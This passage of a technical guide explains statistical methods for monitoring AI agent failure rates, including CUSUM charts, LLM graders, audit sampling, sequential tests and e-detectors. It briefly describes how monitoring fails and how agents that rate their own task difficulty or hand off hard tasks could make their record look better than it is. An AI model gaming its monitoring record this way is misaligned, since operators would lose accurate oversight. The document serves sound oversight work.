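Surgeons have the same problem with patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the CUSUM, the running score described earlier for rare failures, so that each patient's risk before the operation affects the score. Let p be the patient's predicted risk of death and R the increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect, for example 2 for a doubling. (The odds are p/(1 − p).) Each patient changes the score by

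ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) after a death

ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) after a survival

With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 2.5 percent risk of dying adds 0.67, and survival subtracts 0.02. If the risk is about 54 percent, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

Steiner and colleagues applied the chart to 6,994 heart operations at one UK centre between 1992 and 1998. In 461 of them, the patient died within 30 days. They estimated the risks from the first two years and monitored the other five. Without risk adjustment, the chart for trainee surgeons signalled an improvement in 1995, and the chart for an experienced surgeon signalled a deterioration in late 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had received easier cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones.

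The risk-adjusted CUSUM also did better in calculations than a chart that simply added up the difference between actual and expected deaths. With a false alarm every 9,600 patients on average, it needed 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for the simpler chart. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, later used simulations to compare the CUSUM with a widely used plot of this simpler kind, and again found that the CUSUM performed much better.

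For the agent service, the formula simplifies because p is tiny. Each failure adds ln 2, or 0.69, and a week's successes together subtract almost exactly the number of failures expected that week. This is the Poisson CUSUM with a reference value that changes with the mix of tasks, from 5.8 failures in a normal week to 8.7 in a week with twice the usual share of hard tasks.

The adjustment is only as accurate as the predicted risks. Steiner and colleagues warn that some risk factors depend on the surgeon's judgement, so a surgeon can overstate them, knowingly or not, and always seem to do better than predicted. An operator that let its agents rate the difficulty of their own tasks could have the same problem, especially if an update changed the ratings. The operator should base the ratings only on information that is available before the task starts and that the agents don't control.

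Handovers can distort the record too. When a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a consultant took over and the case counted as the consultant's. Similarly, if an agent passes its most difficult tasks to a human halfway through, its recorded failure rate will be too low.

### Moving baselines

Some operators avoid choosing a new baseline by always calculating the limit from the most recent weeks of data. The limit then adapts automatically to new users and new versions, but it also rises if the failure rate slowly rises.

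Suppose the agent service's mean number of weekly failures starts at 4 and grows by 2 percent a week, reaching 11.2 after a year. The table compares the original limit of 10 with a three-sigma limit recalculated each week from the preceding 25 weeks, assuming that the average number of failures over those weeks equals its expected value.

| Week | Mean failures | Chance of crossing the fixed limit of 10 | Moving limit | Chance of crossing the moving limit |
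|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5.2 | 1.7 percent | 10.5 | 1.7 percent |
| 26 | 6.7 | 7.8 percent | 12.1 | 2.0 percent |
| 39 | 8.7 | 25 percent | 14.6 | 3.1 percent |
| 52 | 11.2 | 56 percent | 17.6 | 3.7 percent |

Over the year, the fixed limit gives about eight signals, most of them in the last three months, while the moving limit gives one or two. An engineer who investigated a signal from the moving limit and then saw several normal weeks would probably dismiss it as a false alarm.

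The moving limit fails because at this rate of growth the current mean is always 28 percent above the average of the preceding 25 weeks. The chart therefore has to detect the same small difference every week, however high the failure rate has climbed.

This weakness has been known in medicine for decades. In *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, a 1998 study of heart surgery, Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns adjusted each patient's expected risk for the hospital's recent performance. After every operation, their scheme compared the latest patients with all earlier ones. Steiner and colleagues objected that continual updating could let small, gradual changes go undetected and that it made the chart's average run length very hard to calculate. They acknowledged that updating helps when the first estimate of performance is poor.

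Machine-learning researchers often make the same choice when they monitor for concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that a popular drift detector, the Page-Hinkley test, is mathematically a CUSUM. Quality engineers usually compare new data with a target or a fixed baseline, whereas drift researchers most often use the average of all observations so far, including the current one. For the agent service, averaging every week since the start of the baseline would give a limit of about 13.3 after a year of growth. That is better than 17.6, but the chart would still signal in only one week out of four.

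Leaving a gap between the baseline and the present also helps. If the operator skips the latest 25 weeks and uses the 25 before them, the limit in week 52 is 12.3 and the chance of a signal is 33 percent. It is safest to use a moving limit only for sudden changes and a fixed limit or ceiling for slow ones. Bayesian methods, which a later section explains, can also track a moving rate, but they too need a fixed limit or ceiling to catch slow changes.

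### When people act on the predictions

A model can change the outcomes its operator uses to judge it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, using a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. If the model predicts a high risk, the clinician may book a follow-up appointment. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients would return without an appointment, and the appointments prevent half of these returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the model seems to have become less accurate, although its predictions were right.

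The researchers, from the University of California, San Francisco and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared six CUSUM procedures. These combined three criteria with two sources of data. The criteria were that

- the model's positive and negative predictions stay accurate enough on average
- they stay accurate enough within each of several chosen groups of patients, or
- the predicted risks are not too extreme for any group.

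In the data, either clinicians decided freely which patients got a follow-up appointment, or patients were randomly assigned to get one or not. For comparison, the researchers included a naive procedure that ignored the effect of the appointments.

They tested all of these on simulated patients. After the 500th patient, the true risks rose by 10 or 20 percentage points, for all patients or only some. Each procedure had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The naive procedure was the fastest to detect the change when the risks rose for all patients, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when clinicians began to use it, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the six adjusted procedures, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomising patients sped up detection only when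 the change affected patients who had a follow-up.

Feng and colleagues think the check for extreme predictions, applied to clinicians' ordinary decisions, is a reasonable choice for this model. It needs neither randomisation nor a preliminary study of how clinicians respond. However, it assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome, which nobody can verify from the records alone. The results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how clinicians behave, so they show which methods can fail but not how often hospitals would be misled.

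An AI operator creates the same feedback when it adds human approval for risky actions. Suppose reviewers stop half of the agent service's failures, so the weekly count falls from 4 to 2. If an update then doubles the agents' error rate, the count returns to 4 and a chart with the old baseline shows nothing unusual. The operator can detect the doubling by also counting the failures that reviewers stop, because the total would rise from 4 to 8.

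### Monitoring inputs and calibration

Outcomes such as readmission take a month to observe, so some researchers monitor a model's inputs instead. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), a study led by FDA researchers, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues looked for images that a medical model was not built to read. A neural network converted each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how similar each list was to the average for suitable images.

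In one simulation, a clinic handled 100 CT images a day for 60 days. Up to 1 percent of the images showed the body from the wrong angle in the first month, and 3 to 5 percent did in the second. A three-sigma chart of the daily average signalled once, on day 37, and then returned to normal. A CUSUM signalled two days after the change. In a similar test with chest X-rays, the CUSUM signalled after one day, while the daily averages moved towards the three-sigma limit but didn't cross it.

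Flagging single images was less reliable in the CT test. The method caught 98 percent of the wrong images but also flagged 15 percent of the suitable ones. On a day with 4 wrong images out of 100, it would flag about 15 suitable images along with the 4 wrong ones. The CUSUM also gave several false alarms when tested on detecting children's X-rays among adults'. A change in inputs doesn't show that the model has become less accurate, so a signal from such a chart is a reason to check outcomes.

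Later work by Franck and colleagues returned to outcomes, generalising the surgical CUSUM to monitor calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as a model predicts. The surgical chart detects risks that have all moved in one direction, and the newer chart can also detect predictions that have become too extreme or too cautious. It recalculates its limit by simulation at every step, which keeps the chance of a false alarm constant even when the predicted risks vary.

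In simulations with calibrated predictions, the chart ran for an average of 205 to 234 time points before a false alarm, close to the intended 200. With poorly calibrated predictions, it signalled after 14 to 43. The researchers then trained an image classifier to tell vehicles from animals, using no images of aeroplanes or birds. The chart gave no signal during 8,000 images of familiar kinds, but signalled after 47 images of aeroplanes and birds.

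This was a favourable test, because the new kinds arrived all at once. If they had made up 1 percent of the stream, it would have taken about 4,700 images for 47 of them to appear, and the familiar images in between would have weakened the evidence. The choice of chart also mattered, since two of the four versions, which were designed for different kinds of miscalibration, never signalled. An operator that doesn't know what kind of change to expect should therefore run several charts and accept more false alarms.

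Franck and colleagues recommend investigating the cause of a signal before recalibrating the model. Someone may have updated the model, conditions may have changed or new kinds of object may have appeared. Recalibrating automatically would have the same ratchet effect as setting a new baseline after every update.

Charts of errors can miss a change that leaves the overall error rate the same, for example when a model gets worse at some tasks and better at others. Wu and Apley therefore monitor how strongly new observations would shift the model's fitted parameters from their current values. Their method requires access to the model's internals and doesn't apply directly to common tree-based models. The calibration chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so an operator that rents a model from another company could use it. Neither newer method has strong evidence from medicine yet. The calibration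 chart's main test used ordinary photographs, and Wu and Apley's tests included a simulated physical oscillator.

### How detection errors change the recorded rate

All these charts depend on someone or something recognising a failure. Let the true rate r be the share of tasks in which a failure happens, whether or not anyone counts it. A detector's sensitivity s is the share of these failures that it catches. Its false-positive rate f is the share of sound tasks that it wrongly flags. Then

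observed rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

A better checker can make an unchanged system look worse. Suppose the agent service averages 8 failures a week but its checker catches only half, which gives the recorded average of 4. A new checker that catches 90 percent would record an average of 7.2 a week. A chart with the old limit would then signal after about nine weeks on average.

The operator would still be right to conclude from the new count that the agents' failure rate was too high, even though the agents had not deteriorated. The true rate had been 40 per million all along, above the ceiling of 30, but the old checker had undercounted the failures.

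To keep the chart usable, the operator can run the new checker on stored records from the 25 baseline weeks and calculate a new limit. If the baseline average becomes 7.2, the limit is 7.2 + 3√7.2 = 15.2. If the old records are gone, the operator can run both checkers side by side for several weeks and multiply the old baseline by the ratio of the new checker's count to the old checker's, though the ratio will be imprecise because the counts are so small.

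### LLM graders and rare failures

Many operators use a large language model (LLM) to grade the work of their agents, because people can't read 200,000 transcripts a week. Even a very accurate grader can be useless for counting rare failures. Suppose the true rate is 20 per million and the grader catches 90 percent of failures but also flags one sound task in a thousand. In an average week it flags

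- 3.6 real failures
- 200 sound tasks.

If the failure rate doubles, the weekly total rises from about 204 to 207. Its standard deviation is about 14, so a three-sigma chart would take years to detect the change. False positives would outnumber real failures unless the grader wrongly flagged fewer than about 18 sound tasks per million.

A real grader's false-positive rate can be much higher than one in a thousand. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly judged 3 of the 94 others to be similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2 percent. Detecting agent failures is a different task, so the figure doesn't carry over, but a grader with this rate would flag about 6,400 sound tasks a week at the agent service.

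If the operator knows s and f, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

r = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM graders, with a confidence interval and a method for choosing which examples to label by hand to narrow the interval.

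The correction works for common failures but usually not for rare ones. In the agent service example, the observed rate is 1,018 flags per million tasks. If the operator sets f at its true value of 1,000 per million, the formula gives the correct answer of 20 per million. An estimate of f that is a tenth too low, at 900, gives 131, and one that is a tenth too high gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative estimates with zero, so it corrects any observed rate below 3.2 percent to zero.

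Measuring f precisely enough also takes many checks. By the rule of three, an operator would have to check 150,000 sound tasks and find no false flags to show that f was below 20 per million.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. If a grader catches 20 percent of failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound tasks, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. The paper also warns that reusing the same s and f for a different model assumes the grader makes the same errors on both. An operator should measure s and f again after an update, since the new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

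Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem, because missed failures make the system look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an LLM grader of agents that carry out transactions for users caught only about 20 percent of known types of defect. The paper concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a grader tells us almost nothing about the true rate. The earlier bound of 2 severe failures per million after 1.5 million clean tasks assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it catches only one in five, the bound rises to 10 per million. An operator that has never measured the grader's sensitivity can't calculate a bound.

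### Audit samples

An operator can estimate a detector's errors by having people check a random sample of tasks, including tasks the detector passed. A simple random sample is impractical for rare failures, because 1,000 tasks from the agent service would contain 0.02 failures on average.

A better method is to sample risky tasks more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a risk score picks out 4,000 tasks a week that contain 3 of the 4 failures. If reviewers check 1,000 of these, they will find 0.75 failures a week on average, and each counts as four in the estimate. Reviewers also need to check some of the other 196,000 tasks to learn what the score misses. If they check 1,000 of those, each failure they find counts as 196, so a single one can dominate the estimate for months.

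*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that went to content violating the site's rules. Sampling by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of six to eleven. An LLM labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset to measure the LLM's errors.

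Pinterest found that these errors and changes in topic often caused more of the daily variation than sampling did, so a larger sample alone wouldn't have helped. Providers also update their LLMs, and the share of violations caught varied widely between models. The company therefore keeps the same model version where it can, tests every new version on items with known answers and sometimes relabels old data.

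When the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat a sudden rise as suspect until the LLM has labelled the same items again and experts have checked the most influential ones. This is sensible, but an operator that rechecked only rises would remove false positives from bad weeks and leave missed failures in good ones, so its record would look better than its true performance. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify Pinterest's account, because the company keeps the actual rates confidential.

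### Late labels and publicity

Operators often learn of failures late. Suppose customers report half of the agent service's failures in the week they happen, and the rest over the following three weeks. The count for the latest week will then average 2 instead of 4. If the failure rate doubles, that count will average 4, which looks normal.

The operator can wait three weeks for each count to be complete, or compare early counts only with early counts from the baseline. For early counts the mean is 2 and the limit is 6.2, so the operator acts when a count reaches 7.

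| The operator charts | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete counts, three weeks late | 352 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| Early counts | 221 weeks | 9.0 weeks |

If the failure rate doubles, waiting is slightly better on both measures. If it rises tenfold, however, the early counts would almost certainly show the change in the first week, three weeks sooner than waiting would, so an operator concerned about sudden failures should keep both charts. The operator should also monitor the reporting delay, because faster reporting can raise the early count without any new failures. If a simpler complaint form raises the share of failures reported in the first week from a half to three quarters, the early count rises by 50 percent.

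Publicity can change the share of failures that customers report. Suppose the service has 16 failures a week and customers normally report a quarter of them. If a news story about AI agents leads customers to report half, the recorded count doubles from 4 to 8 a week. If this lasted a month, the weekly chart would have a 56 percent chance of giving a false alarm. User reports can also be a poor guide when there is no such publicity. At Pinterest, they correlated only weakly with the measured rate of violations.

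The operator should therefore record when each failure happened as well as when someone reported it. If a story prompts customers to report old failures, the counts for the weeks before the story will rise too, and a deterioration that began after the story couldn't cause that. The operator can also compare customers' reports with the failures its own checker finds, which don't depend on customers' willingness to complain.

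## Can the record be checked continuously without too many false alarms?

An operator can check its record every week and still control false alarms, but the threshold must account for the repeated checks. An ordinary significance test assumes a single check of a fixed amount of data.

Suppose the operator of the agent service keeps a running total of failures and tests each week, at the 5 percent level, whether the total differs from what the baseline predicts. If the failure rate never changes, the normal approximation gives a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm in five tests, 25 percent in 20 and 32 percent in 50. Twenty independent tests would give 64 percent. The chance is lower with running totals because each one shares most of its data with the last, but it keeps growing, and an operator that never stops testing is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

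Checking the record repeatedly can also produce false reassurance. The baseline record of severe failures did not quite show that their rate was below 2 per million. If the operator retested every week until the result fell below the 5 percent cutoff, a service with a true rate of exactly 2 per million would eventually pass.

### Many charts at once

Keeping many charts has a similar effect. Suppose a larger operator tracks fifty independent categories of failure, each averaging 4 failures a week, and acts when any of them reaches 11. Each chart has a false-alarm probability of 0.0028 a week, so the chance of at least one false alarm somewhere is

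1 − (1 − 0.0028)⁵⁰ = 0.13

The operator would get a false alarm about every seven and a half weeks, although each chart alone gives one in nearly seven years.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the charts. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) does this for several monitors of one system, which needn't be independent and can even use the same observations. With fifty charts, each may have a false-alarm probability of only 0.000057 a week, which means acting at 15 failures instead of 11. This raises the average time to notice that one category's rate has doubled from 5.4 weeks to 58. An operator should therefore keep separate charts only for categories that it would treat differently.

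### Two kinds of guarantee

Designers of monitors either guarantee a minimum average run length before a false alarm, such as 352 weeks, or limit the probability of ever raising one, for example to 5 percent. The second guarantee is much stronger, because a chart with an average run length of 352 weeks is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, design detectors of both kinds and compare their delays. The stricter guarantee adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and it can leave some changes undetected for good. Their detectors aren't given the normal rate in advance, so an early change can look like the normal state of the process, and a detector that almost never gives a false alarm must sometimes miss such a change.

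A minimum average run length suits monitoring that has no end date and in which a false alarm takes an engineer a day to investigate in the logs. The agent service's weekly chart is an example. A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is better when the response to an alarm is expensive or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a product or telling customers that it has become unsafe. It also suits a question the operator will settle only once, such as whether a new release fails more often than the old one.

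### Wald's test and vaccine surveillance

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the first method for testing a hypothesis after every observation, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two failure rates chosen in advance. After each observation, the operator divides the probability of the whole record under the higher rate by its probability under the lower rate. The operator accepts the higher rate if this likelihood ratio is large enough, accepts the lower rate if it is small enough, and otherwise keeps observing.

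For severe failures, the operator might compare a rate of 1 per million with 2 per million, or 0.2 failures a week with 0.4. Each failure doubles the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower, and each week multiplies it by e^(−0.2), or 0.82. If α is the permitted chance of wrongly accepting the higher rate and β the chance of wrongly accepting the lower, Wald's approximate boundaries are (1 − β)/α for accepting the higher rate and β/(1 − α) for accepting the lower. With α at 5 percent and β at 10 percent, these are 18 and 0.105. The operator would accept the lower rate after about eleven weeks without a severe failure. Accepting the higher rate would take at least five failures, because four can raise the ratio only to 16.

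Wald's test is very sensitive to the choice of the higher rate, as Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain. Vaccine researchers usually can't say in advance whether a harmful vaccine would double a risk or multiply it by ten. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that analyses health records every week, therefore uses a variant called the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If c events have occurred and μ were expected, the logarithm of the ratio is

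LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise.

Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data makes large ratios more common, so the threshold must be higher. Researchers calculate it before surveillance begins, and according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022), it depends on the permitted error, the number of looks and the amount of data expected at each look. For surveillance that lasts until the expected number of events reaches 10, with a 5 percent chance of a false signal, Kulldorff and Silva give a threshold of 3.47 for the logarithm of the ratio.

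The operator would expect 10 severe failures from the agent service in 50 weeks, or 2.4 by the end of week 12. In the invented series used earlier for the CUSUM, 7 had occurred by then, which gives an LLR of 2.89. An eighth failure in week 13 raises the LLR to 3.59, so MaxSPRT signals in the same week as the CUSUM.

With this critical value, a single severe failure in the first ten hours of surveillance would also trigger a signal. Kulldorff and Silva consider that inappropriate for vaccines already in use, so they calculated the effect of requiring a minimum number of events before a signal. The next table converts some of their results to the agent service's 0.2 severe failures a week, assuming that the rate has doubled from the start.

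| Length of surveillance | Minimum failures for a signal | Chance of detecting the doubling | Average time to a signal, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 1 | 69 percent | 20.7 weeks |
| 50 weeks | 3 | 73 percent | 20.4 weeks |
| 100 weeks | 1 | 92 percent | 34.8 weeks |
| 100 weeks | 3 | 94 percent | 33.1 weeks |

Requiring at least three failures before a signal improves both measures, because the test no longer uses part of its 5 percent false-alarm allowance on signals from one or two events. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six. They also argue that a surveillance programme should prioritise fast signals over finishing early, since people outside the programme are using the product in the meantime. The same is true of an AI service with many customers.

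MaxSPRT treats the normal rate as known, but the 5 severe failures in the baseline are also compatible with a true rate of 2 per million. If that were the true rate, the test would raise a false alarm in 69 percent of 50-week periods.

### Building an e-process

MaxSPRT also needs a planned end date, unlike an e-process, which is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 no matter when the operator chooses to stop. Methods whose guarantees hold whenever the operator stops are called anytime-valid.

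The usual explanation involves a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets repeatedly against the hypothesis. The bets are fair, meaning that the gambler can't expect to gain if the hypothesis is true. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated agent that should move right with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 if the agent moves right and by 0.4 if it moves left. Even at 0.85, the probability most favourable to the gambler, the expected multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair across the whole range. If the gambler still becomes rich, that is strong evidence that the range is wrong.

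For the agent service, the hypothesis is that each task fails with a probability p of at most p₀. The operator chooses a higher probability p₁ and uses the likelihood ratio as the multiplier:

- p₁/p₀ for each failed task
- (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) for each successful task.

If the true probability is p, the expected multiplier is

1 + (p − p₀)(p₁ − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀))

This equals 1 when p = p₀ and is less than 1 when p is lower, so the bet is fair for every rate the hypothesis allows. This holds even if the true rate varies from task to task, provided it never exceeds p₀.

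The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5 percent. Ville's inequality, proved by Jean Ville in 1939, implies that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 1/20, the expected wealth would be above 20 × 1/20 = 1, but fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above the starting amount of 1.

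Let p₀ be the baseline rate of 20 per million and p₁ be 40 per million. A week with x failures then multiplies the wealth by 2ˣ × e^(−4). The data for the following five weeks are invented.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Multiplier | 1.17 | 4.69 | 0.29 | 9.38 | 2.34 |
| Wealth | 1.17 | 5.50 | 1.61 | 15.1 | 35.4 |

The wealth passes 20 in week 5, so the operator raises an alarm. The weekly c chart gives no alarm in any of the five weeks, because no count reaches 11. An ordinary test planned in advance for the end of week 5 would have given stronger evidence. A service averaging 4 failures a week has 34 or more in five weeks only 0.27 percent of the time, while a wealth of 35.4 corresponds to an error of 1/35.4, or 2.8 percent. The wealth gives weaker evidence because it allows the operator to check every week.

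The operator can also set p₀ at its ceiling, the highest rate it will tolerate, instead of at its baseline. With p₀ at 30 per million and p₁ still at 40, the wealth after the same five weeks is 0.80. The record is good evidence that the rate has risen above 20 per million but no evidence that it exceeds the ceiling.

Clustered failures can invalidate the guarantee. If one customer's request fails five times in a row, the chance of each failure after the first is far above p₀, and the five failures multiply the wealth by 32, which is enough by itself to trigger an alarm. The operator should count episodes rather than individual failures, as on the c chart for clustered failures. A cautious operator would also set p₀ at 24 per million, the upper end of the baseline's confidence interval.

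### Changes that come late

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the average time a likelihood ratio takes to raise an alarm is about ln(1/α) divided by the mean growth of its logarithm per period. If the agent service's failure rate has doubled, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 8 ln 2 − 4 = 1.55 a week. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is ln 20 = 3.00, so the formula gives 1.9 weeks. The true average is about three weeks, because the operator looks only at the end of each week and the wealth usually overshoots the threshold.

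This assumes that the rate doubles when monitoring begins. In a normal week, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by 1.23 on average. After 25 normal weeks, the gambler has lost almost everything and must win it back before raising an alarm, which takes about 22 weeks in total.

E-detectors solve this by sending in a new gambler every week. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add up the wealth of all the gamblers so far, or use a version that resembles a CUSUM and restarts whenever the old evidence becomes worthless. If Lₜ is the multiplier for week t, the two scores are

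Sum: Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM version: Mₜ = Lₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)

Each new gambler brings a stake of 1, so the expected score can't exceed the expected number of weeks played. If an operator acts when the score reaches 352, the average run length is therefore at least 352 weeks. In the five-week example, the score reaches 96, and a sixth week with 8 failures would take it to 457.

E-detectors don't require the data to follow a Poisson distribution or any other particular distribution. Shin and colleagues applied theirs to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as apparently the first methods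 with a proven average run length for many problems of this kind.

An operator that wants the stricter guarantee can give later gamblers smaller stakes, so that all the stakes add up to no more than 1. For example, the gambler who starts in week s could receive 1/(s(s + 1)). The next table lists estimates, based on the growth formula, of how long each method takes to detect a doubled rate. The overshoot adds roughly another week.

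| Method | Doubling at the start | After 25 normal weeks | After 100 normal weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process, at most a 5 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm | 1.9 weeks | 22 weeks | 81 weeks |
| New gamblers with shrinking stakes, same guarantee | 2.4 weeks | 6.2 weeks | 7.9 weeks |
| E-detector, average run length of at least 352 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 3.8 weeks |

A single e-process is suitable for testing a new release from its first day. For a service that has been running normally for months, one of the other two is a better choice.

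### How much excess can go undetected

An e-process with one chosen alternative may never detect a smaller rise. In the example, the wealth grows on average only if the service has more than 4/ln 2 = 5.8 failures a week, or 29 per million. If the rate settled at 28 per million, the service would have about 83 extra failures a year, and the gambler would probably keep losing.

The operator can avoid this by dividing the starting capital among bets on several failure rates, such as 25, 30, 40 and 80 per million. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* notes that a strategy with less starting capital must earn more to raise an alarm by itself. With a quarter of the capital, each bet must multiply its stake by 80 instead of 20. If the failure rate were 28 per million, the bet on 30 would take about 16 weeks to do that, and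 the service would have had about 26 extra failures by then.

Some excess will accumulate before any such alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that one monitor of this mixed kind keeps the excess below a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of planned tasks. With a single alternative, the excess can grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

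A monitor that adjusts its own threshold is worse at limiting excess. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses monitors that raise the threshold after an alarm and lower it slightly after each quiet period, so that alarms occur at a target frequency α. If the monitored quantity drifts upwards by c per period and the threshold moves in steps of size η, the long-run frequency of alarms is

α + c/η

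The alarm rate depends on how fast the quantity is drifting, not on how far it has already risen. Suppose the agent service's operator aims for an alarm in 2 percent of weeks, about one a year, with a step of 2 failures. If weekly failures rise by 0.04 a week, the operator will get two alarms a year instead of one. The operator could hardly notice the difference, yet the service's weekly average would rise by about two failures every year. The moving baseline has the same weakness, and the remedy is again a fixed limit.

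### Separating harmless from harmful shifts

A monitor that detects any change will also raise alarms about harmless ones. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to build one that ignores changes a model can adapt to. Their example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If more young adults arrive, the model should do at least as well as before, because its training data included many such patients and their risk is low. If patients are much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe is especially severe in children, the model's predictions may become dangerous.

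The method starts from conformal prediction, which turns a model's prediction into a range that should contain the right answer with a stated probability, such as 90 percent. For each new case, the monitor measures how wrong the prediction was and ranks the error among past errors. If the new cases resemble the old ones, all ranks are equally likely. The monitor bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and its wealth grows when unusually large or small errors become common.

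WATCH runs two such monitors:

1. One looks only at the inputs, such as patients' ages. When its wealth crosses a threshold, WATCH begins to adapt.
2. The main monitor looks at the prediction errors. Once adaptation has begun, WATCH gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new inputs, so it compares the model's errors on older patients mainly with its earlier errors on older patients.

If only the input monitor reacts, WATCH treats the shift as harmless. If both react, the inputs have moved too far for the adaptation to work. If only the main monitor reacts, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as with the new microbe.

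In a test on medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The prediction ranges still contained the right answer at least 90 percent of the time, so the shift was harmless by that measure. On average over 200 runs, a standard monitor raised an alarm but WATCH did not. In a test with increasingly bright images, WATCH raised an alarm only at the brightest of three levels.

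The researchers also changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and compared WATCH with earlier methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track how often outcomes fall outside the ranges. The figures are the average number of cases each method took to detect the change.

| Data | WATCH, limit on ever giving a false alarm | Tracking misses, same limit | WATCH, average run length | Tracking misses, same run length |
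|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict guarantee, WATCH was more than three times as fast. With an average run length of 20,000 cases, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. The standard betting monitor was about as fast as WATCH in every comparison, so the benefit of the adaptation is fewer unnecessary alarms.

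Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their main theorem. Earlier versions omitted a necessary condition, which is that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. They report that this condition holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results remain valid.

WATCH can adapt to harder cases by widening its prediction ranges, which keeps the ranges valid but makes them less useful. A monitor of this kind could therefore raise no alarm while harder tasks pushed the failure rate above the ceiling, so a change it treats as "harmless" may still matter to an operator.

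### A monitor that kept raising alarms

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested whether the assumptions held in a realistic system. It added a filter to three forecasting models to correct their forecasts using recent errors. A betting monitor like the one in WATCH, but without its adaptation to new inputs, tracked the size of the filter's errors and changed the filter's settings after an alarm. The alarm threshold was 20, chosen to limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5 percent.

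The researchers ran the system on five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic, without corrupting the data. If the guarantee had held, they would have expected alarms in at most about 7 of 135 runs. The monitor raised alarms in all 135, from 18 to 1,340 per run.

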